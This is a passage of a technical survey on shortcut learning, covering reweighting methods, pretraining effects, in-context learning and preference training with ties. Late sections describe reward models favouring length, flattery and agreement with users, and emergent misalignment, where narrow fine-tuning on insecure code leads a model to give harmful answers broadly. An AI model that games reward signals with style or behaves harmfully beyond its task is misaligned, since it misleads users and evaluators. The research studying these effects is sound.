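In a further pruning experiment, the researchers found that the features were partly entangled in earlier layers. They pruned the network to 80% of its weights, keeping those that mattered most for training data that excluded benign photographs with patches. Accuracy on malignant photographs rose from 37% to 45% when there was a patch and fell from 57% to 49% when there wasn't. The network had become much less sensitive to the patch, but some of the discarded connections had evidently carried information about both the patch and the lesion.

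### Finding the minority group from early mistakes

Last-layer retraining needs data with known groups. Just Train Twice tries to avoid needing group labels in the training data by exploiting the order in which a network learns features. It trains a first network briefly, collects the training examples that network gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. If the first network has learned only the background, the examples it gets wrong are exactly the minority group.

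This makes the method a test of the theory that shortcuts come first. The usual measure of success is the *Jaccard score*, which compares the set of mistakes A with the true minority group B:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a set of 1,000 images at q = 0.95, 50 are minority images. If the first network's mistakes are exactly those 50, J = 1, and counting each of them 19 times makes the groups equal. If the network instead makes 100 mistakes, 40 on minority images and 60 on difficult majority images, then J = 40/110 = 0.36. Counting all 100 images 19 times gives the minority a total weight of 770 and the majority 2,030, so the effective agreement rate is still 0.725. The second network's training set also now contains many more copies of difficult majority images.

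In 2024, Qiu and colleagues found that on parities, coloured digits and Waterbirds, a network's reliance on the shortcut rises sharply early in training, before it has learned much about the core feature, and its mistakes identify the minority group well. On the hard staircase and hard photograph tasks, the network learns both features together. However long they trained it, the overlap between its mistakes and the minority group, measured by the Jaccard score, stayed below 0.5. Even when they used the best set of mistakes to train a second network, its worst-group accuracy was only 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs.

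The shortcut still did harm on both tasks, as the earlier table shows. So a shortcut can make a network less reliable even if the network doesn't learn it first and it isn't much easier than the core feature. However, this kind of method works only if the network learns the shortcut first.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the common benchmarks hide the problem because their shortcuts are unusually easy to learn. Distinguishing a 0 from a 1, or red from green, takes far less training than distinguishing a car from a truck. Methods developed on such data can solve only the easiest form of shortcut learning yet appear to solve it in general. CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments are flawed tests of the theory for different reasons. Training on them follows no consistent pattern, some of the text labels are ambiguous, and the methods Qiu and colleagues tested identified the minority groups poorly.

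Published accuracies for Just Train Twice also depend heavily on tuning, which normally uses validation data with group labels. In 2023, Puli and colleagues reported 71.7% accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group, while other comparisons list 86.0%.

### Memorization-guided selection

A newer method learns the shortcut on purpose. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, first train a biased network that gives more weight to whatever it already finds easy. After each pass through the data, example i gets a new weight

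$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\mathrm{median}(\ell)}\right)$$

where ℓ_i is its current loss. Examples that fit the shortcut have low losses, so they count for more in the next pass, and the network becomes increasingly biased.

They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second network's outputs. The second network therefore gets little training signal from images that the first already classifies correctly. If the first network had learned just the best background-only score, the majority and minority groups would initially have equal total influence on the second network's training, as if the data were balanced.

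An example's average loss over the first network's training measures how hard its shortcut is, and its average loss over the second's measures how hard its core feature is. Average loss is a substitute for measuring how much a network must memorize an example to get it right, and it takes less compute. The method selects examples with hard shortcuts, which should be the minority group, and uses the second score to help fill the remaining places from the majority. An ordinary network is then trained only on the selected examples.

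The theorem behind the method describes the first moments of training in a very wide network with a fixed neural tangent kernel. It assumes that the network is the sum of two subnetworks with no shared weights, one for each feature. The core subnetwork's kernel has strength β_c and the shortcut subnetwork's has strength β_s. At the start, when the average output is zero, the expected margins grow at the rates

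$$\text{majority: } \tfrac12\bigl[\beta_c + (2q-1)\beta_s\bigr] \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac12\bigl[\beta_c - (2q-1)\beta_s\bigr]$$

The core feature raises both margins. The shortcut raises the majority margin and lowers the minority one, and the factor 2q − 1 appears because the minority examples partly cancel the majority's influence on the shortcut. If

$$(2q-1)\,\beta_s > \beta_c$$

then for some time the expected margin is negative for every minority example and positive for every majority example. At q = 0.95, the shortcut's kernel needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature's.

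This justifies looking for the minority group among early mistakes, but only under assumptions that already contain much of the conclusion. Le and colleagues' evidence casts doubt on one of them, the separate subnetworks. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the effect lasts, or whether the network later learns the core feature. In a more general version, where feature strengths vary between examples, a minority example with a clear bird and a faint background can have a rising margin from the start. The first network would get such an example right, so a method based on its mistakes would miss it.

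Fazla and Hashemi check the condition with a linear model with two inputs, β_c·y and β_s·a, where a is the shortcut's sign. They report that the minority's peak loss changes as predicted. But scaling an input by β multiplies its kernel strength by β², so the theorem's condition for this model is (2q − 1)β_s² > β_c². At q = 0.75, the minority loss should start rising once β_s/β_c passes 1.41, whereas the condition they tested puts the change at 2. The experiment supports the general trend better than the exact threshold.

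The main results are for selections of 10% of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Ordinary" means training on the full dataset with balanced classes, and the balanced selection is a random 10% drawn using group labels. The retraining figures for Waterbirds and coloured digits come from earlier publications.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Last-layer retraining | Balanced 10% | Memorization-guided 10% |
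|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits (q = 0.995) | 56.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain probably comes from balancing the groups. The training set has 240 minority images, so a selection of about 480 can include all of them and be half minority. Using group labels to choose a balanced selection did just as well. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The method's advantage over balanced selection is clearest on MetaShift and the coloured digits, though on the digits the balanced selections varied widely between runs.

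These results show that a deliberately biased network can find useful minority examples without group labels. On Waterbirds, the background influenced the network's outputs much sooner than the bird did, as the theorem requires. Fazla and Hashemi did not test the method on the hard staircases or hard photographs, where the two features develop together and the first network might also learn the core feature.

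## Pretraining and language models

*Pretraining* means training a network on a large general dataset. For a language model, this is ordinary text whose words the model learns to predict. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. When fine-tuning begins, the network already computes many features, and Marty and colleagues suggest that this can shorten the description of a rule that uses them.

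If pretraining shortens the core rule, the network should need fewer counterexamples to learn it. Suppose there are 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the core feature determines the label, and the core rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut rule. Under the description-length theory, the network switches to the core feature once encoding the shortcut's mistakes takes more than 1,000 bits, which happens at about 130 counterexamples. If pretraining has reduced the difference to 100 bits, 9 are enough. If it has made the core rule shorter than the shortcut rule, the network should use the core feature even at q = 1. But pretraining can also shorten the shortcut rule, and then the network needs more counterexamples.

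### A model with two weights per feature

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a diagonal linear network. Each feature passes through its own hidden weight and output weight, and its effect on the output is the product of the two. Pretraining enlarges the hidden weights of the features it uses. Fine-tuning starts by resetting every output weight to γ. The network then learns features with large hidden weights faster, because a small change to their output weights has a large effect.

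Their theorem gives the solution that fine-tuning reaches when it brings the squared error to zero. For a core feature and a shortcut that take identical values in every fine-tuning example, it implies

$$\frac{w_c}{w_s} = \frac{r(b_c)}{r(b_s)}, \qquad r(b) = 2c\left(1+\sqrt{1+b^2/c^2}\right)+\gamma^2$$

Here b is the weight a feature had after pretraining and c measures the scale of the initial weights, which is assumed equal in the two layers. With c = 0.01 and b = 1 for any feature that pretraining used:

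| Feature used in pretraining | γ | Core weight : shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 : 1 |
| Core | 0 | 50 : 1 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 : 50 |
| Core | 3 | 1.2 : 1 |

Networks fine-tuned on the same data can therefore learn opposite rules, depending on which feature they used in pretraining. Large new output weights remove most of this effect, as the last row shows. Anguita and colleagues confirmed in image networks and Transformers that the initial weights affect how well a fine-tuned network generalizes, but their experiments did not have a core feature competing with a shortcut.

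*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that image networks also resisted shortcuts better when their feature-extracting layers had been trained on clean data, though these networks made more errors on fully skewed datasets.

### Predicting reliance from extractability

After fine-tuning on sentence pairs, BERT, an early pretrained language model, predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this overlap did have the label "entailment". Yet simple classifiers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy. The question of why BERT used word overlap, the weaker feature, led to the most direct test of shortcut learning in text.

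Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether a model learns the shortcut or the core feature depends on the minority share and on how extractable each feature is after pretraining. They measured extractability by prequential coding, the method Marty and colleagues later used, which gives each feature a code length in bits. The *relative extractability* of the core feature is the shortcut's code length divided by the core feature's. A value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

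They first tried this on a small network without pretraining. They trained it on 200,000 examples, each a sequence of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2.

| Core feature | Cost of core feature (thousand bits) | Cost of shortcut (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242 | 0.37 |
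| The first and last numbers match | 398 | 0.37 |

With the easiest core feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. With the hardest, it kept making errors even when a large share of them were. The description-length theory agrees in this last case. Even if half the examples are counterexamples, the best predictions from the shortcut alone cost about 138,000 bits, far less than 398,000. (The comparison is rough. Guessing every label would cost only 200,000 bits, and the measured cost is higher because the classifiers overfitted when they had seen only a few examples.)

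The main experiment used 20 datasets of artificial English sentences, which models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. The core feature was one of three grammatical rules, such as agreement between subject and verb. The shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words. For example, "ever" is grammatical in "No student who was wrong ever resigned" but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". Both sentences contain a negation word, so a model that relies only on negation would classify both as grammatical.

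Each training set had 2,000 sentences, and the minority share ranged from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, the researchers recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model classified almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The table gives the rank correlation between that share and each of three measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that the measure ordered the 20 datasets perfectly.

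| Model | Ratio of costs | Difference in costs | Shortcut's cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.49 |

The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, they learned it even without counterexamples. The description-length theory implies that the difference between the two features' description lengths should matter, and this difference was a slightly better predictor than their ratio in three of the five models. In RoBERTa, though, the shortcut's description length alone predicted about as well as either. The LSTM results are the least informative because the LSTM could learn only 11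 of the 20 core features in isolation.

The theory predicts both the order of the datasets and the number of counterexamples each needs, but these correlations test only the order. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that the relationship is causal. They compared different features within each model, so other differences between the features could contribute to the correlations. Changing the pretraining while keeping the tasks fixed would be a stronger test.

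### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that paired a linguistic feature, which was the intended one, with a surface feature. For example, one task paired "the main verb ends in -ing" with "the sentence contains *the*".

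At q = 1, both rules fit every training example, so the test uses sentences for which the rules give different answers. The score is the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic rule, from +1 if the model always follows that rule to −1 if it always follows the surface rule. The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

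| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Around 0 |

When trained without counterexamples, only the public model often followed the linguistic rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured capitalization over the linguistic features.

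The theory predicts this pattern, but differences in network size and type of text may explain part of the trend. The researchers chose among network sizes for each amount of text, using smaller ones to avoid overfitting when there was little text, and the public model also trained on news and web pages.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to prefer them. Most models, even those with little pretraining, could learn most of the features when fine-tuned on unambiguous data. But a model can pass this test and still need many examples to extract a feature. The later change in preference may simply reflect features continuing to become easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues measured how hard features are to extract, and doing the same for each of the RoBERTa models would show whether any separate preference remains.

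### A shortcut from pretraining

A medical example suggests that pretraining can also supply a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) asked Llama-70B, without fine-tuning or examples, to extract patients' drug use from clinical notes. The model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that mentioned alcohol use and 29% of those that did not. For smoking, the error rates were 61% and 30%. The paper attributes this to associations between substances in the pretraining text, which is plausible, but these error rates can't establish it.

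Three examples in the prompt reduced the errors significantly. A smaller model, Llama-8B, made even fewer errors after fine-tuning on clinical notes. Its error rates were 32% with the cue and 12% without it for alcohol, and 36% and 7% for smoking. The gap between the two rates, which is closer to a measure of reliance on the cue, fell from 37 to 20 points for alcohol but only from 31 to 29 for smoking. Most of the improvement on smoking therefore came from fewer errors overall, not from less reliance on the cue. The comparison also involves two different models.

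### Rules inferred from a prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and these examples, like training data, can fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two GPT-3 models on prompts whose examples fitted two rules. In sentiment tasks, both models usually relied on sentiment rather than sentence length or the presence of a word such as "food". On sentence pairs and reading questions, the original model tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned model tended to rely on meaning, perhaps because it had been trained on similar tasks.

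Later work varied the amount of evidence in the prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested whether Gemma-2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, could turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Some verbs, such as "cut", are the same in both tenses, so they also fit the simpler rule of copying the input. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the model was still 95% accurate, and in most of its errors it copied the input.

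Three counterexamples were therefore enough, whereas most of the RoBERTa models needed tens in fine-tuning. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that already knows the past tense has little left to learn from the prompt. In the same paper, replacing the model's internal representations of the three informative examples with ones from prompts that contained no ambiguous verbs sharply reduced accuracy. The model had evidently encoded the informative examples differently because ambiguous ones were present.

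*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on two tasks. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a pool that fitted several rules or from one that pointed more strongly to a single rule. The test questions were the same for both pools. Accuracy was higher with the second pool on both tasks, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. So adding examples didn't make up for their ambiguity, just as more training data can't separate two features at q = 1.

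### Length and style in preference training

Developers also train language models on comparisons. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The core feature is answer quality, and common shortcuts are length, formatting and agreement with the user.

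*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' test to reinforcement learning and found that fine-tuned models favoured features that were easier to extract. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature and compared the models' choices with people's. Adding training pairs in which the answer with the favoured style was marked as worse reduced the average disagreement with people by 6.9% and the models' average skew towards the style by 10.6%.

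### Why reliance can survive unlimited data

A method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse it for a model whose score for an answer is a weighted sum of features. Let Δ_c and Δ_s be the differences in core and shortcut features between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If θ_c and θ_s are the changes in the model's weights since the start of DPO, the margin is

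$$m = \beta\,(\theta_c\cdot\Delta_c + \theta_s\cdot\Delta_s)$$

where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss is the familiar logistic loss, so DPO here amounts to classifying pairs of answers.

While margins are small, each pair's pull is about ½ − m/4. Setting the average update to zero gives

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu$$

where μ holds the average feature differences and Σ the average products of those differences. Moya and colleagues identify two sources of reliance in this equation. Preferred answers may have more of the shortcut on average, for example by being longer, or the shortcut may correlate with the core features. They prove that either condition generically makes θ_s nonzero. Since μ and Σ describe the distribution and not the sample, more data from the same distribution won't change the result.

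But the two effects can cancel. Suppose every preferred answer is better by one unit of quality, and is longer by one unit in 95% of pairs and shorter by one unit in the rest. Then μ = (1, 0.9), the correlation term in Σ is also 0.9, and the solution is θ_c = 2/β and θ_s = 0. More generally, if people's choices follow a logistic model of the core features alone, DPO with unlimited data gives the shortcut no weight. So in this kind of model, reliance on the shortcut can persist with unlimited data only if the shortcut helps predict the choice even when the core features are known, or if the model describes the choices imperfectly. The first case is like the blurred bird photographs, where the best rule for the training data uses the background.

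### What a tie does to the weights

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in shortcut features, and labelling either answer as the winner at random. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out what each tie does to the weights. A tie has no core difference, so if d is its shortcut difference, its margin is m = β θ_s·d. Averaged over the two possible labels, its loss is

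$$\ell = -\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\right]$$

which is lowest at m = 0. The gradients are

$$\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell = 0, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s}\ell = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The core gradient is zero because the core features cancel in the comparison. For the shortcut, the two labels produce opposing gradients, and the label that contradicts the model's current prediction produces the larger one, so gradient descent moves the margin towards zero. The factor tanh(m/2) is 0.76 at a margin of 2, 0.10 at a margin of 0.2 and zero at a margin of 0, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. The ordinary comparisons stay in the training set and still train the core weights.

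In the simplest case, where all shortcut directions vary equally and core and shortcut features are uncorrelated, ties multiply the shortcut weights by

$$\frac{p\,v}{p\,v+(1-p)\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

where p is the share of ordinary comparisons, v is the variance of the shortcut differences in them and v_tie is that variance in the ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, the factor is 0.75 for equal variances and 0.375 if the ties vary five times as much. Ties with large differences in the shortcut thus work better, but the weights never reach exactly zero.

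### Tests on hotels and emojis

The first paper tested this on a language model that had to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, while details such as the building's age and lobby size correlated with value only in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
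| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties greatly improved accuracy without any loss on the original distribution. The second model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, which is odd because any remaining reliance on the correlation should make accuracy lower under reversal. The ties may have overcorrected, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty. In a smaller network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as ordinary data increased, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties.

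*Selective Tie Learning* then examined which ties are worth including. Under further assumptions, the best choice based on margins alone is to include the ties with the largest margins in either direction, because those are where the model's unwarranted preference is strongest. In a log-linear model, the formula for a single tie's effect matched the observed change with a relative error of 4.2%. It also correctly identified the ties that would increase reliance, which a tie can do because the other weights readjust.

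For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers trained on the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers with emojis added. In training, the safe answer was always the preferred one and usually had more emojis. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed at test time, accuracy was:

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

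These are clean tests of the mechanism, but their setup favours the theory in two ways. First, in this version of the hotel task, a hotel's value included a random term, and the shortcut details correlated with the total, so they carried information that price, distance and rating lacked. This is the condition for lasting reliance on a shortcut. Second, the researchers knew the shortcuts and could build ties by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis. In practice, someone has to judge that two answers are equally good. The discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* covers this limit. If developers can check only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection, ties can reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but can't teach it to tell good answers from those that merely pass careful inspection.

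### When the unintended rule is the general one

In *emergent misalignment*, a language model learns a rule that is too broad, whereas the usual worry is a rule too narrow to work elsewhere. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training data fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", and no example separates the two (q = 1). Which rule the model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, including whatever pretraining has made easy to express.

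If a general rule is easier for the model to learn than a narrow one, it should be hard to train the model to an equally low loss while keeping the change in its behaviour narrow. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. None gave similar or lower training loss with better behaviour outside that domain. This fits the prediction, but varying the schedule explores only a small part of the solutions training could reach. To show that the general solution is easier to learn, an experiment must also produce a narrow solution and compare the two, for example by the size of the weight change each needs to reach the same loss, or by how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed.

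Adding examples of good behaviour from other subjects supplies some of the missing counterexamples. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited amount of such data during fine-tuning and found a consistent trade-off between learning the intended skill and remaining aligned. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks, including one that uses a dataset of bad medical advice.

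### Predictions tested on language models

Experiments on language models directly support the predictions that models need fewer counterexamples when the core feature is relatively easy to extract, and that ties reduce reliance on a known shortcut. The evidence on counterexamples comes mainly from tests of models from 2020 or earlier on generated sentences, and the evidence on ties comes from controlled tasks on models as small as 1 billion parameters. The experiments on much larger models varied the examples in a prompt, and most theories of gradient descent don't cover learning from a prompt.

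The quantitative predictions about training are largely untested at this scale. None of these experiments compared the predicted number of counterexamples with the number a model needed, or measured how much the core feature's gradient shrinks once a language model has learned a shortcut. Researchers could test the first prediction by reusing Warstadt and colleagues' design. They would measure both features' costs in each pretrained model, calculate the minority share at which the totals become equal, and fine-tune with shares above and below it.
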